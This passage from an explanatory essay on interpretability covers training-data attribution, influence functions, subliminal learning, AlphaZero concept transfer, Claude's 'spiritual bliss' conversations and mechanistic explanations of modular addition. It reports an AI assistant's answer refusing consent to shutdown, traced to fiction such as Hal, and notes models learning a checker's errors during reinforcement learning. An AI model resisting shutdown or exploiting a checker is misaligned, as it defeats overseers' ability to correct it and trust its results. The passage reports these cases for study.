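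The lack of a match is also weak evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code snippets with renamed variables. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, the renaming broke up the matches, and the true source often no longer ranked first. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. The 1% is not surprising, since a decision may be only a word or two long, but the low overlap overall means that copying cannot explain most of what the model wrote.

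### Estimating what one document changed

To find out whether a document caused an answer, researchers could train the model twice, once with the document and once without it, but they would have to train a new model for every document they wanted to test. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, avoid retraining by estimating how the model's output would change if training had given one document slightly more weight.

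For a document z and some measure f of the output, such as how probable the model finds its own answer, the formula is

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- θ is the list of all the model's weights after training.
- L(z, θ) is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text of z. ∇L is its gradient, which describes how the document pushes on each weight.
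- H, the Hessian, describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists that push. It is a table of how each slope of the average loss changes as each weight moves. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push into the distance that the weights would actually move.
- ∇f is the rate at which the measure f changes as each weight goes up. The ᵀ means that one multiplies these rates by the movements of the weights and adds up the products.
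- The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that makes the loss smaller.

Suppose a model has a single weight and always outputs that weight as its forecast of the temperature at noon. Its training data is nine days with an average of 20 degrees, and the loss is the squared error, so training sets the weight to 20. How would a tenth day, at 30 degrees, change the forecast? The slope of the loss on that day is 2 × (20 − 30) = −20. The Hessian is 2, because the slope of a squared error rises by 2 for every degree. The forecast is the weight itself, so ∇f is 1, and the influence is

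−1 × ½ × (−20) = 10

This is a rate of change, so we multiply it by the weight given to the new day. The new day should count as much as each of the nine others, or one-ninth, so the estimated change is 10/9, or about 1.1 degrees. Retraining on all ten days would give a forecast of 21, a change of 1 degree. The estimate is slightly too high because the formula assumes the forecast keeps changing at the same rate as the new day's weight increases.

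A language model's Hessian is too large to compute. It has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 52 billion weights it would have almost three sextillion entries (a 3 followed by 21 zeros). In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to use influence functions on a model of that size, up from a previous maximum of about 300 million weights. They treated the network's layers as independent and approximated each layer's part of the Hessian using two much smaller tables, one for the activations entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. They also searched only a fraction of the training data, since every document they considered needed its own gradient.

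The formula also assumes that training has reached the one best set of weights, but developers stop training before that point, and many sets of weights may be equally good. Grosse and colleagues adjusted the Hessian to account for this, so their estimates measure something slightly different, namely how the finished model would change if it trained a little more on the document while its weights and outputs stayed close to their present values. They checked their estimates against this change, but did not check how well it reflects what happened in the original training.

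In one test, researchers examined an AI assistant's answer that refused consent to being shut down and said it enjoyed living and learning. For the model with 52 billion weights, the most influential training passage they found was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal seems lonely and pleads with its crew to stay. Another was about a man close to death in a desert. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer, and one of them was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. The sources of the larger model's answer seem to include novels about talking computers, though a reader who saw only the answer might take it as an expression of the model's own feelings.

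The influence on a typical answer was spread over many documents, so the models were not simply reciting a few of them. A document had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. For example, "The capital of Peru is Lima" would help a model complete "The capital of Peru is", but "Lima is the capital of Peru" would hardly help. This limitation makes sense if a system learned by predicting the next word, but would be odd if it had some direct access to the truth.

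### Looking up facts, learning methods

Language models can also solve problems that nobody has written down before. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to investigate how. They gave 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions to each of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. One factual question asked for the name and height of the world's tallest mountain. The reasoning questions asked for simple arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or the value of x in an equation. Ruis and colleagues then ranked 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data by their influence on each answer, and searched the top 500 for the answers.

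| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

The larger model's figure was probably lower because its factual questions were more obscure (one asked when the Beinecke Library opened). For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found steps of the answer in documents that ranked below the top 500, so the answers to the reasoning questions were not simply missing from the 5 million documents.

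Many of the highly ranked documents showed how to do the calculation. One document for the slope questions was a short program that divides the difference in height between two points by the horizontal distance between them. Such explanations appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different, whereas the answers to most factual questions each depended on different documents.

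This suggests that the models learned a method from many examples and applied it to new numbers, as a child who has learned long division can divide numbers that are not in the textbook. A correct answer missing from the training data is therefore not evidence of a mysterious source.

The 5 million documents were only a small sample of the pretraining data, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead rely on rare documents that the sample missed. They think this unlikely, partly because the influential documents were so relevant and partly because a model should hardly need rare documents for a sum as simple as 7 − 4. The second reason is good for simple sums but weaker for harder problems. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) provides some support of a different kind. Models that trained first on abstract, structured data later learned better from ordinary language, code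 and mathematics, which suggests that practice with procedures carries over.

### Leaving a subject out

Influence functions only estimate what would happen if the training data were different. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) changed the data and trained new models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Before training some of these models, they removed documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Many of these were presumably harmless, since the researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little.

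Checking that a model doesn't know a subject is hard because it can beat chance on a multiple-choice test without that knowledge. On the test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore also used a version that never showed the model the options together, and measured the probability it gave each answer separately. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not fall, and they were slow to learn the missing subject, even when trained on 300 million tokens of text about it.

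However, the filtered models could answer the question when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, so they could still read about the subject even though they lacked the facts. This fits Ruis and colleagues' finding that facts seem to depend on particular documents, while general skills seem to depend on a broad range of them.

The filtering experiment is more direct evidence than any influence estimate, because the researchers changed the data while keeping the model's design and the amount of training the same. However, it covered only one subject and fairly small models. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from related ones.

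O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about the same subject, expecting the models to do even worse. Instead, the models' scores often went up, so a document's content evidently doesn't always predict its effect on a model. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess well on the tests.

### A preference hidden in numbers

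Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is an odd example of this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) describes the original experiment. Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the owl instruction, on these numbers. The student came to prefer owls too.

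The preference for owls came from the instructions the researchers gave the teacher. Nobody reading the numbers would find anything about owls in them, and OLMoTrace would not help, so we still need to explain how the numbers could carry the preference.

Blank and colleagues compared the teacher's activations with and without the instruction. The instruction shifted the activations in roughly the same way each time, so the researchers could add that shift directly, as a fixed list of numbers called a steering vector, and get much the same effect as the instruction. When the student learned to imitate the numbers the teacher wrote, its activations shifted in a similar direction. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote them, the student acquired almost none of the preference. They could also predict which preferences would fail to spread. For raccoons, rabbits,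 giraffes and frogs, adding the vector did not make the model favour the animal, and students did not pick up those preferences either.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the paper's tests, the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student that learned to favour wolves named them in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

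Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, although it was usually much weaker. Most of their models had only 160 million weights, compared with several billion in the other two studies, which may partly explain the different results.

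Tang and colleagues also counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's sequences, then generated random numbers with the same frequencies. In one family of small models, these random numbers passed on between 40% and 92% of the preference that the teacher's own sequences did, and in another family between 5% and 36%. So part of the signal, and sometimes most of it, is that some numbers occur more often than others. Anyone could count these frequencies, but the counts wouldn't reveal any connection to animals.

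Individual numbers can have such links. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a model in which raising the probability of "owl" also raised that of "087", and putting "087" in the prompt could make the model favour owls. This can't be the whole explanation. Blank and colleagues point out that student models still acquired preferences from data without linked numbers.

Because of subliminal learning, filtering out every document that mentions a subject may not remove every influence related to it if an AI model wrote some of the training data. Most of the experiments on subliminal learning concerned simple preferences, though, and they give little reason to think that a list of numbers could teach a student model the facts of virology.

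### Chess without human games

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network started with random weights. Before each move, a search procedure tried out possible continuations, guided by the network's estimates of which moves were good and who was winning. Training then adjusted the network so that its estimates better matched the results of the search and of the finished games. The improved network made the next search better, and this cycle repeated over a huge number of games.

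Much of what AlphaZero learned in this way was already familiar to chess players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's activations. But some of AlphaZero's moves looked strange even to experts. If a neural network can contain superhuman knowledge, AlphaZero is a good place to look for it.

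In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract this knowledge and teach it to people. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines its search had considered, and looked for patterns of activation that were stronger throughout the chosen line. They then kept only the patterns that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also discarded patterns that were just as easy to reconstruct from human games as from AlphaZero's own.

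The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, where solving a puzzle meant finding AlphaZero's move. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved, and together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward.

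In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which later allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. Chess players knew each idea separately, but one grandmaster called a plan based on the same concept "not natural".

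Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It tested only four grandmasters and had no control group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The first round may also have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. Still, the results are some evidence that people could learn at least part of what AlphaZero had discovered, even though nobody had written it down.

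Language models can go beyond their training texts in a similar way when a program can check their answers. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but a program can easily check the answer 83 and 97 by multiplying them, without knowing the answer in advance. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts. If it makes 10,000 attempts, about ten will pass the check, and reinforcement learning makes the steps in those ten more likely. The model may then succeed once in a hundred attempts and start solving some harder problems.

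After many rounds, such a model may produce a program or a mathematical proof that doesn't appear in any text. The result comes from the training data that made the first attempts possible, the search through many attempts, and the feedback from the checker. Researchers can record all three. The model also learns the checker's errors, because training rewards any answer that passes, even if it is wrong.

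This kind of learning needs a result that a program can check, such as a win, loss or draw in chess. No program can check whether someone should leave their partner, so AlphaZero's success is no reason to expect superhuman answers to the personal questions people bring to chatbots.

### Claude's "spiritual bliss"

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' behaviour, describes conversations between two copies of Opus 4. Researchers connected the copies and let them talk, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most were writing about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or blank space to represent silence. In 200 such conversations, the word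 "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times each, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says that it was unexpected and emerged without intentional training. It could still have come from training, which can produce associations nobody intended, such as the one between the number 087 and owls.

The most likely explanation is that small tendencies grew through repetition. A model slightly inclined towards warmth and philosophy replies to a copy with the same inclination, which replies more warmly still. *Claude Finds God*, Asterisk's interview about the conversations, mentions a similar explanation by the writer Scott Alexander. The conversations did develop gradually. When the copies could end the conversation at any point, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual part began.

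However, Claude also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where it had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. So it did not need a free conversation with a copy of itself, and the tendency must have been fairly strong to begin with.

Amplification does not explain why the conversations drifted towards spirituality rather than another subject. Training data is the obvious candidate. People have written a great deal about meditation and cosmic oneness, as well as science fiction about conscious machines, and Grosse and colleagues' result about Hal shows that such stories can influence what a model writes about itself. Fine-tuning a model to be friendly and thoughtful could have strengthened the tendency. These are plausible guesses, but Anthropic's account of the conversations does not trace the drift to particular documents or compare versions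 of Claude with different fine-tuning.

When the researchers showed Claude the transcripts, it called the states positive and joyous, assuming it had experiences at all. This is weak evidence that Claude was describing a real experience because, as Anthropic points out, the company had trained its models to be helpful, not to report accurately on their internal states. Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025) is more sceptical and notes that developers benefit when people believe that a model "understands". That might be a reason to publicise the transcripts, but it does not explain why the models wrote them.

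The transcripts that Anthropic published contain familiar phrases about eternity, gratitude and silence. A well-read person could have supplied all the information in them.

### Where tracing falls short

Outside researchers could not settle the question about Claude without its training data. Liu and colleagues note that developers often keep this data secret, and OLMoTrace can search only data it has access to. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material out of their pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked. Developers could trace their own models' knowledge far better than outsiders can.

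Even with the training data, estimates of which documents influenced a model are uncertain. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of actually removing or emphasising documents. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues describe a newer method in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026). They take a text the model has written, train the model slightly towards it and slightly away from it, and see which training documents become easier or harder for the model to predict. Their method beat earlier ones on measures of influence, but they still call finding the most influential data a "fundamental open problem".

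Different methods can also point to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. In a copyright dispute, for example, a company might prefer a method that finds little influence from the plaintiff's books.

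Knowing where a model learned to do something does not explain how it does it. Ruis and colleagues can identify a computer program that helped teach a model about slopes, but this does not show how the model subtracts one number from another. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) has started to connect the two questions by tracing which training data forms particular circuits inside a model, and by changing that data to check the result. Researchers still have to examine the network itself to find out what a circuit computes.

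## What does a full explanation of a small network look like?

Researchers have come closest to explaining a whole network mechanistically with small networks that do arithmetic. In the best-known case, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a network learned to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 on reaching 113.

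Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On an ordinary clock p is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. With p = 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37.

The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, but it has only a little over 200,000 weights. It represents each input number as a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. An attention step combines the embeddings of the two inputs in proportions that depend on the inputs, and a layer of 512 neurons processes the result. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the highest-scoring one.

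### A sudden improvement

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised the answers. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of late generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking. Someone who watched only the test scores would have seen no progress for thousands of passes and then a sudden improvement, which might persuade them that the network had had a flash of insight.

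### Adding on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network arranges the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. It stores each number's position as the cosine and sine of its angle, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with adding lengths along a line, as on a slide rule. On a circle, a sum larger than a full turn wraps around, so the network gets the remainder without dividing.

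Suppose p is 7 and the network has to add 5 and 4. The sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. Each step round the circle is one-seventh of a turn, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. The network works with coordinates, and two identities from school trigonometry turn the coordinates of two angles into those of their sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

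For 5 and 4 these give

(−0.2225)(−0.9010) − (−0.9749)(−0.4339) = −0.2225

(−0.9749)(−0.9010) + (−0.2225)(−0.4339) = 0.9749

The point with these coordinates is at 102.9 degrees, which is exactly where the number 2 sits.

The network still has to turn this point into an answer. It gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where a and b are the inputs and k is a whole number called the frequency. The cosine is largest, at 1, when c is the right answer. If k is 1, the numbers go round the circle once, in order. If k is 2, each number is two steps on from the last, so they go round twice, and different numbers end up next to each other. Here are the scores for 5 + 4 with p = 7:

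| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its nearest rivals score 0.623. On a circle of 113 numbers, the nearest rivals would score 0.998, so the lead would be much smaller. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the lead, because a wrong answer that scores well on one circle scores badly on another. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every other candidate scores −0.5.

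For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, and the network used only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2. Some wrong answers further away score higher than the neighbours, but none can reach 5, since that would require a perfect score on all five circles.

### Checking the explanation

Nanda and colleagues had not built circles into the network, so they needed evidence that it used them. They first looked for repeating patterns in its weights. Any list of 113 numbers can be broken down into waves of different frequencies, and a random list would contain some of every frequency. The embeddings contained significant amounts of only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of these. The weights from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of cosines and sines at those five frequencies,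 with less than 0.55% left over. A sum of five cosines like those in the table, each with a suitable multiplier, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

These patterns could have been a by-product of some other method, so they also changed the network and measured its loss on the test pairs:

| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using one frequency | Up 3%, with no effect on accuracy |
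| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | Down 70% |
| Remove the cosines and sines of the five frequencies from the neurons' output | Up from almost zero to 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so without the five frequencies the network did worse than random guessing. Keeping only those frequencies improved its performance, presumably because the rest was mostly noise.

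### What happened before the leap

The explanation also accounts for grokking. Nanda and colleagues calculated two progress measures on saved copies of the network from earlier in training. The first is the loss with only the five key frequencies kept, and it falls as the circle method improves. The second is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the circle method instead of memory.

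During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its ordinary scores hardly moved, but both measures showed the circle method forming. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the network lost what it had memorised. Its performance on unseen pairs jumped only then, as the last stage of a gradual change.

The likely cause is weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks all the weights a little. The circle method needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of separate answers, so weight decay favours it. The network did not grok without weight decay or some similar constraint. Barez and colleagues report that in 2023 Varma and colleagues used this idea of competition between two circuits to predict two new effects, and then observed both. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has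 learned the general method goes back to memorising when it trains on less data. Successful predictions like these are better evidence for an explanation than a fit with what researchers had already seen.

Nobody could have used the progress measures to forecast the leap, however, because calculating them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since explained how training selects those frequencies. The paper studies a simpler network, without attention, on sums modulo 23. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned grows much faster than the others until it dominates the neuron. The proofs mostly concern a simplified neuron that squares its input. For another simplified network, *Alternating Gradient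 Flows* (2025) predicts the order in which the frequencies appear.

### A clock or a pizza?

A few months after the first explanation, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks can solve the same task by a different method. They called the method of adding angles the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

A Pizza network takes the point halfway between the two inputs, which lies inside the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, these halfway points lie on a single line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line, or thin slice of pizza, the point is on. In the example with p = 7, the point halfway between 5 and 4 is at 231.4 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees, a full turn plus 102.9, which is the position of 2. This method needs absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute, whereas the Clock needs multiplication.

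The Pizza is weak when the inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their halfway point is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Its scores are the Clock's multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. With k = 1, this factor is 0.901 for inputs 5 and 4, but only 0.223 for 3 and 0. With k = 2, the factor for 3 and 0 is 0.901, so using several circles helps here too.

This difference gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the methods apart. When they isolated one circle at a time in a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Networks with ordinary attention looked more like Clocks, and some seemed to use both methods at once. By a strict criterion, only 34% of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The others had embeddings in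 the shape of lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left largely unexplained. An explanation of how one network adds correctly therefore does not necessarily apply to others.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the distinction between Clocks and Pizzas. They examined the inputs to the neurons in one Clock and one Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both networks, the inputs formed a flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle, as the Pizza does. A true Clock would have produced the edge of a circle. They argue that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not arise in practice.

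Many of the same researchers had already proposed a more general account in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). They compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in all the groups. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p, which helps explain why five can be enough when p is 113.

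None of this undermines the finding that the network Nanda and colleagues studied relies on five frequencies and scores its answers with cosines. The dispute is about how the layers in between combine the two inputs, and the scores alone are a poor guide to that. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) found that the overall scores of a Pizza network fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, so someone who looked only at the scores would have named the wrong method. Each neuron also responded weakly to a second frequency, twice its main one, which made up for the Pizza method's weakness with opposite numbers.

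### Proofs as a test of understanding

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the network's algorithm. But *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed formal definition of a "mechanistic description", so they have none of a full one either. Yip and colleagues object that the 2023 explanation still leaves the layer of neurons a black box, because it describes what goes into the layer and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other.

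Compact proofs can measure how much an explanation leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the method on small transformers that have to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running such a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves how accurate it is, but takes no understanding of how it works. Someone who has that understanding should be able to prove that the network is accurate with much less calculation.

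These networks give more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up in size, and then copy whatever they attend to. Because the researchers knew how the parts fit together, they could prove that a network that is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers in them, must also be right on related inputs. They then had to check only the simple ones. Where an explanation doesn't cover part of the network, the researchers have to assume in the proof that this part does as much harm as possible. A poor explanation therefore leads to a long proof or a weak guarantee.

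| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the basic structure of the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use a more detailed explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The figures are averages over 151 networks. The guarantee in the last row is weaker because the detailed explanation relies on an inexact simplification of the network. Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle was small errors with no visible pattern. These errors mostly don't accumulate in the real network, but anyone writing a proof has to assume they do unless they can explain why not. The researchers suspect there is often no short explanation.

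Yip and colleagues used the same test on modular addition. They interpreted the layer of neurons as estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one for each neuron. This let them guarantee, without trying every pair of inputs, that the estimate was off by no more than 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The actual error was only 3% to 5%. A wrong account would be unlikely to give a useful guarantee, so theirs must capture something real, but the gap between the guaranteed and actual error shows that it is incomplete.

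### Two explanations of the same network

Compact proofs have been most useful in a disagreement about a network that combines permutations, which are ways of rearranging things. Five cards, for example, have 120 permutations. Carrying out one permutation after another always has the same effect as a single permutation, which the network has to compute from the first two.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, a square table of numbers, then multiplies the two matrices and finds the permutation whose matrix matches the product. This extends the method of adding angles, since rotating a circle is also multiplication by a matrix. Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. On their account, each neuron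 handles a class of permutations, such as all those that move the second card to fifth place. If the answer is not in the class, the neuron raises the scores of the permutations outside it.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. The first account did not explain how the network multiplies matrices. The second fit many possible sets of weights, some of which would give bad results. In the newer account, the matrices shuffle a small set of points among themselves, such as the corners of a tetrahedron in a network for four cards. This explains why networks for five cards in the first study learned one type of matrix more often than another of the same size. The favoured type needs at least 25 neurons, and the other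 needs 100.

Wu and colleagues then turned the explanations into proofs for 100 networks. Proofs from the account based on classes guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. Proofs from their own account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. These proofs guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of those networks differed from the account in specific ways. The team claims to understand only about half of the networks it trained, a more modest and precise claim than either earlier team could make.

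A weak guarantee doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, since someone might still find a better proof based on it. Interventions, the more usual tests, have a weakness too. Stander and colleagues used them to support their account, but when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not have been working that way, the results still seemed to support it. Interventions can be better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them.

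### From 113 numbers to language

Researchers have since found similar methods in other small networks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the circle method to multiplication. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so one can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. An earlier study of multiplication found every frequency in use and no clear pattern, which suggests that a network can look disordered simply because researchers have put the numbers in the wrong order.

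*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. It also grokked and used waves and trigonometric identities. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a two-layer transformer looks up the values of variables and then adds them, so the explanation has to cover both operations and the connection between them.

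These cases show that opacity can be temporary. When Power and colleagues reported grokking, nobody could say what such a network was computing. The network became less opaque in Humphreys's sense in 2023, and again in the years that followed, because people learned more about it while its weights stayed the same.

These results are much weaker evidence that researchers could explain a large network in the same way. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on this one task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most detailed explanations still concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests. The errors that weakened Gross and colleagues' guarantees could also be worse in a network with many layers, because each layer can magnify errors from the one before.

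Modular addition is also unusually convenient to study. Mathematicians understood it completely before anyone trained a network to do it, so researchers knew what kinds of method to look for, and they could check every possible input quickly. Nobody can list every question people might ask a language model, and most of those questions have no formula for the right answer. Researchers who look for circuits in language models therefore usually study one narrow behaviour at a time.

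## How much of a large language model can be explained today?

Researchers have not explained any large language model as completely as they have explained the small network that adds modulo 113. They can say what many of a model's parts respond to, follow the main steps behind some of its answers, and translate its activations into English, though the translations contain mistakes. These results can't be combined into a single percentage, because some are measured in neurons, some in prompts, and some in how often an investigator uncovers a hidden motive.

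### More concepts than neurons

An obvious first step is to study single neurons. In InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014, researchers found a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic, and language models seem to contain many of them.

The usual explanation is superposition, which *Superposition Memorization and Double Descent* defines as a network representing more features than it has neurons. If each neuron stood for one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent only 1,000 concepts. It could represent many more if each concept corresponded to a combination of neurons.

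*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this by fitting five concepts into two neurons. The two activations are the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper, and each concept has its own direction from the centre, 72 degrees from the next. For example, "apple" might lie at 0 degrees, with "heart" and "dog" 72 degrees to either side. To measure how strongly a concept is present, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of that concept's direction and adds the two results.

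If only "heart" is present, it scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.31, which is weak enough for the network to ignore. If "heart" and "dog" are both present, their coordinates add up to (0.62, 0). "Apple" then scores 0.62, while "heart" and "dog" score only 0.19 each, so the network would wrongly detect an apple. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

A network can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose "dog" raises the activations of two neurons equally, while "bread" raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both concepts because the concepts lie along the diagonals of the neurons' activation space. This isn't superposition, since there are only two concepts for two neurons and the concepts don't interfere with each other.

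### Sparse autoencoders

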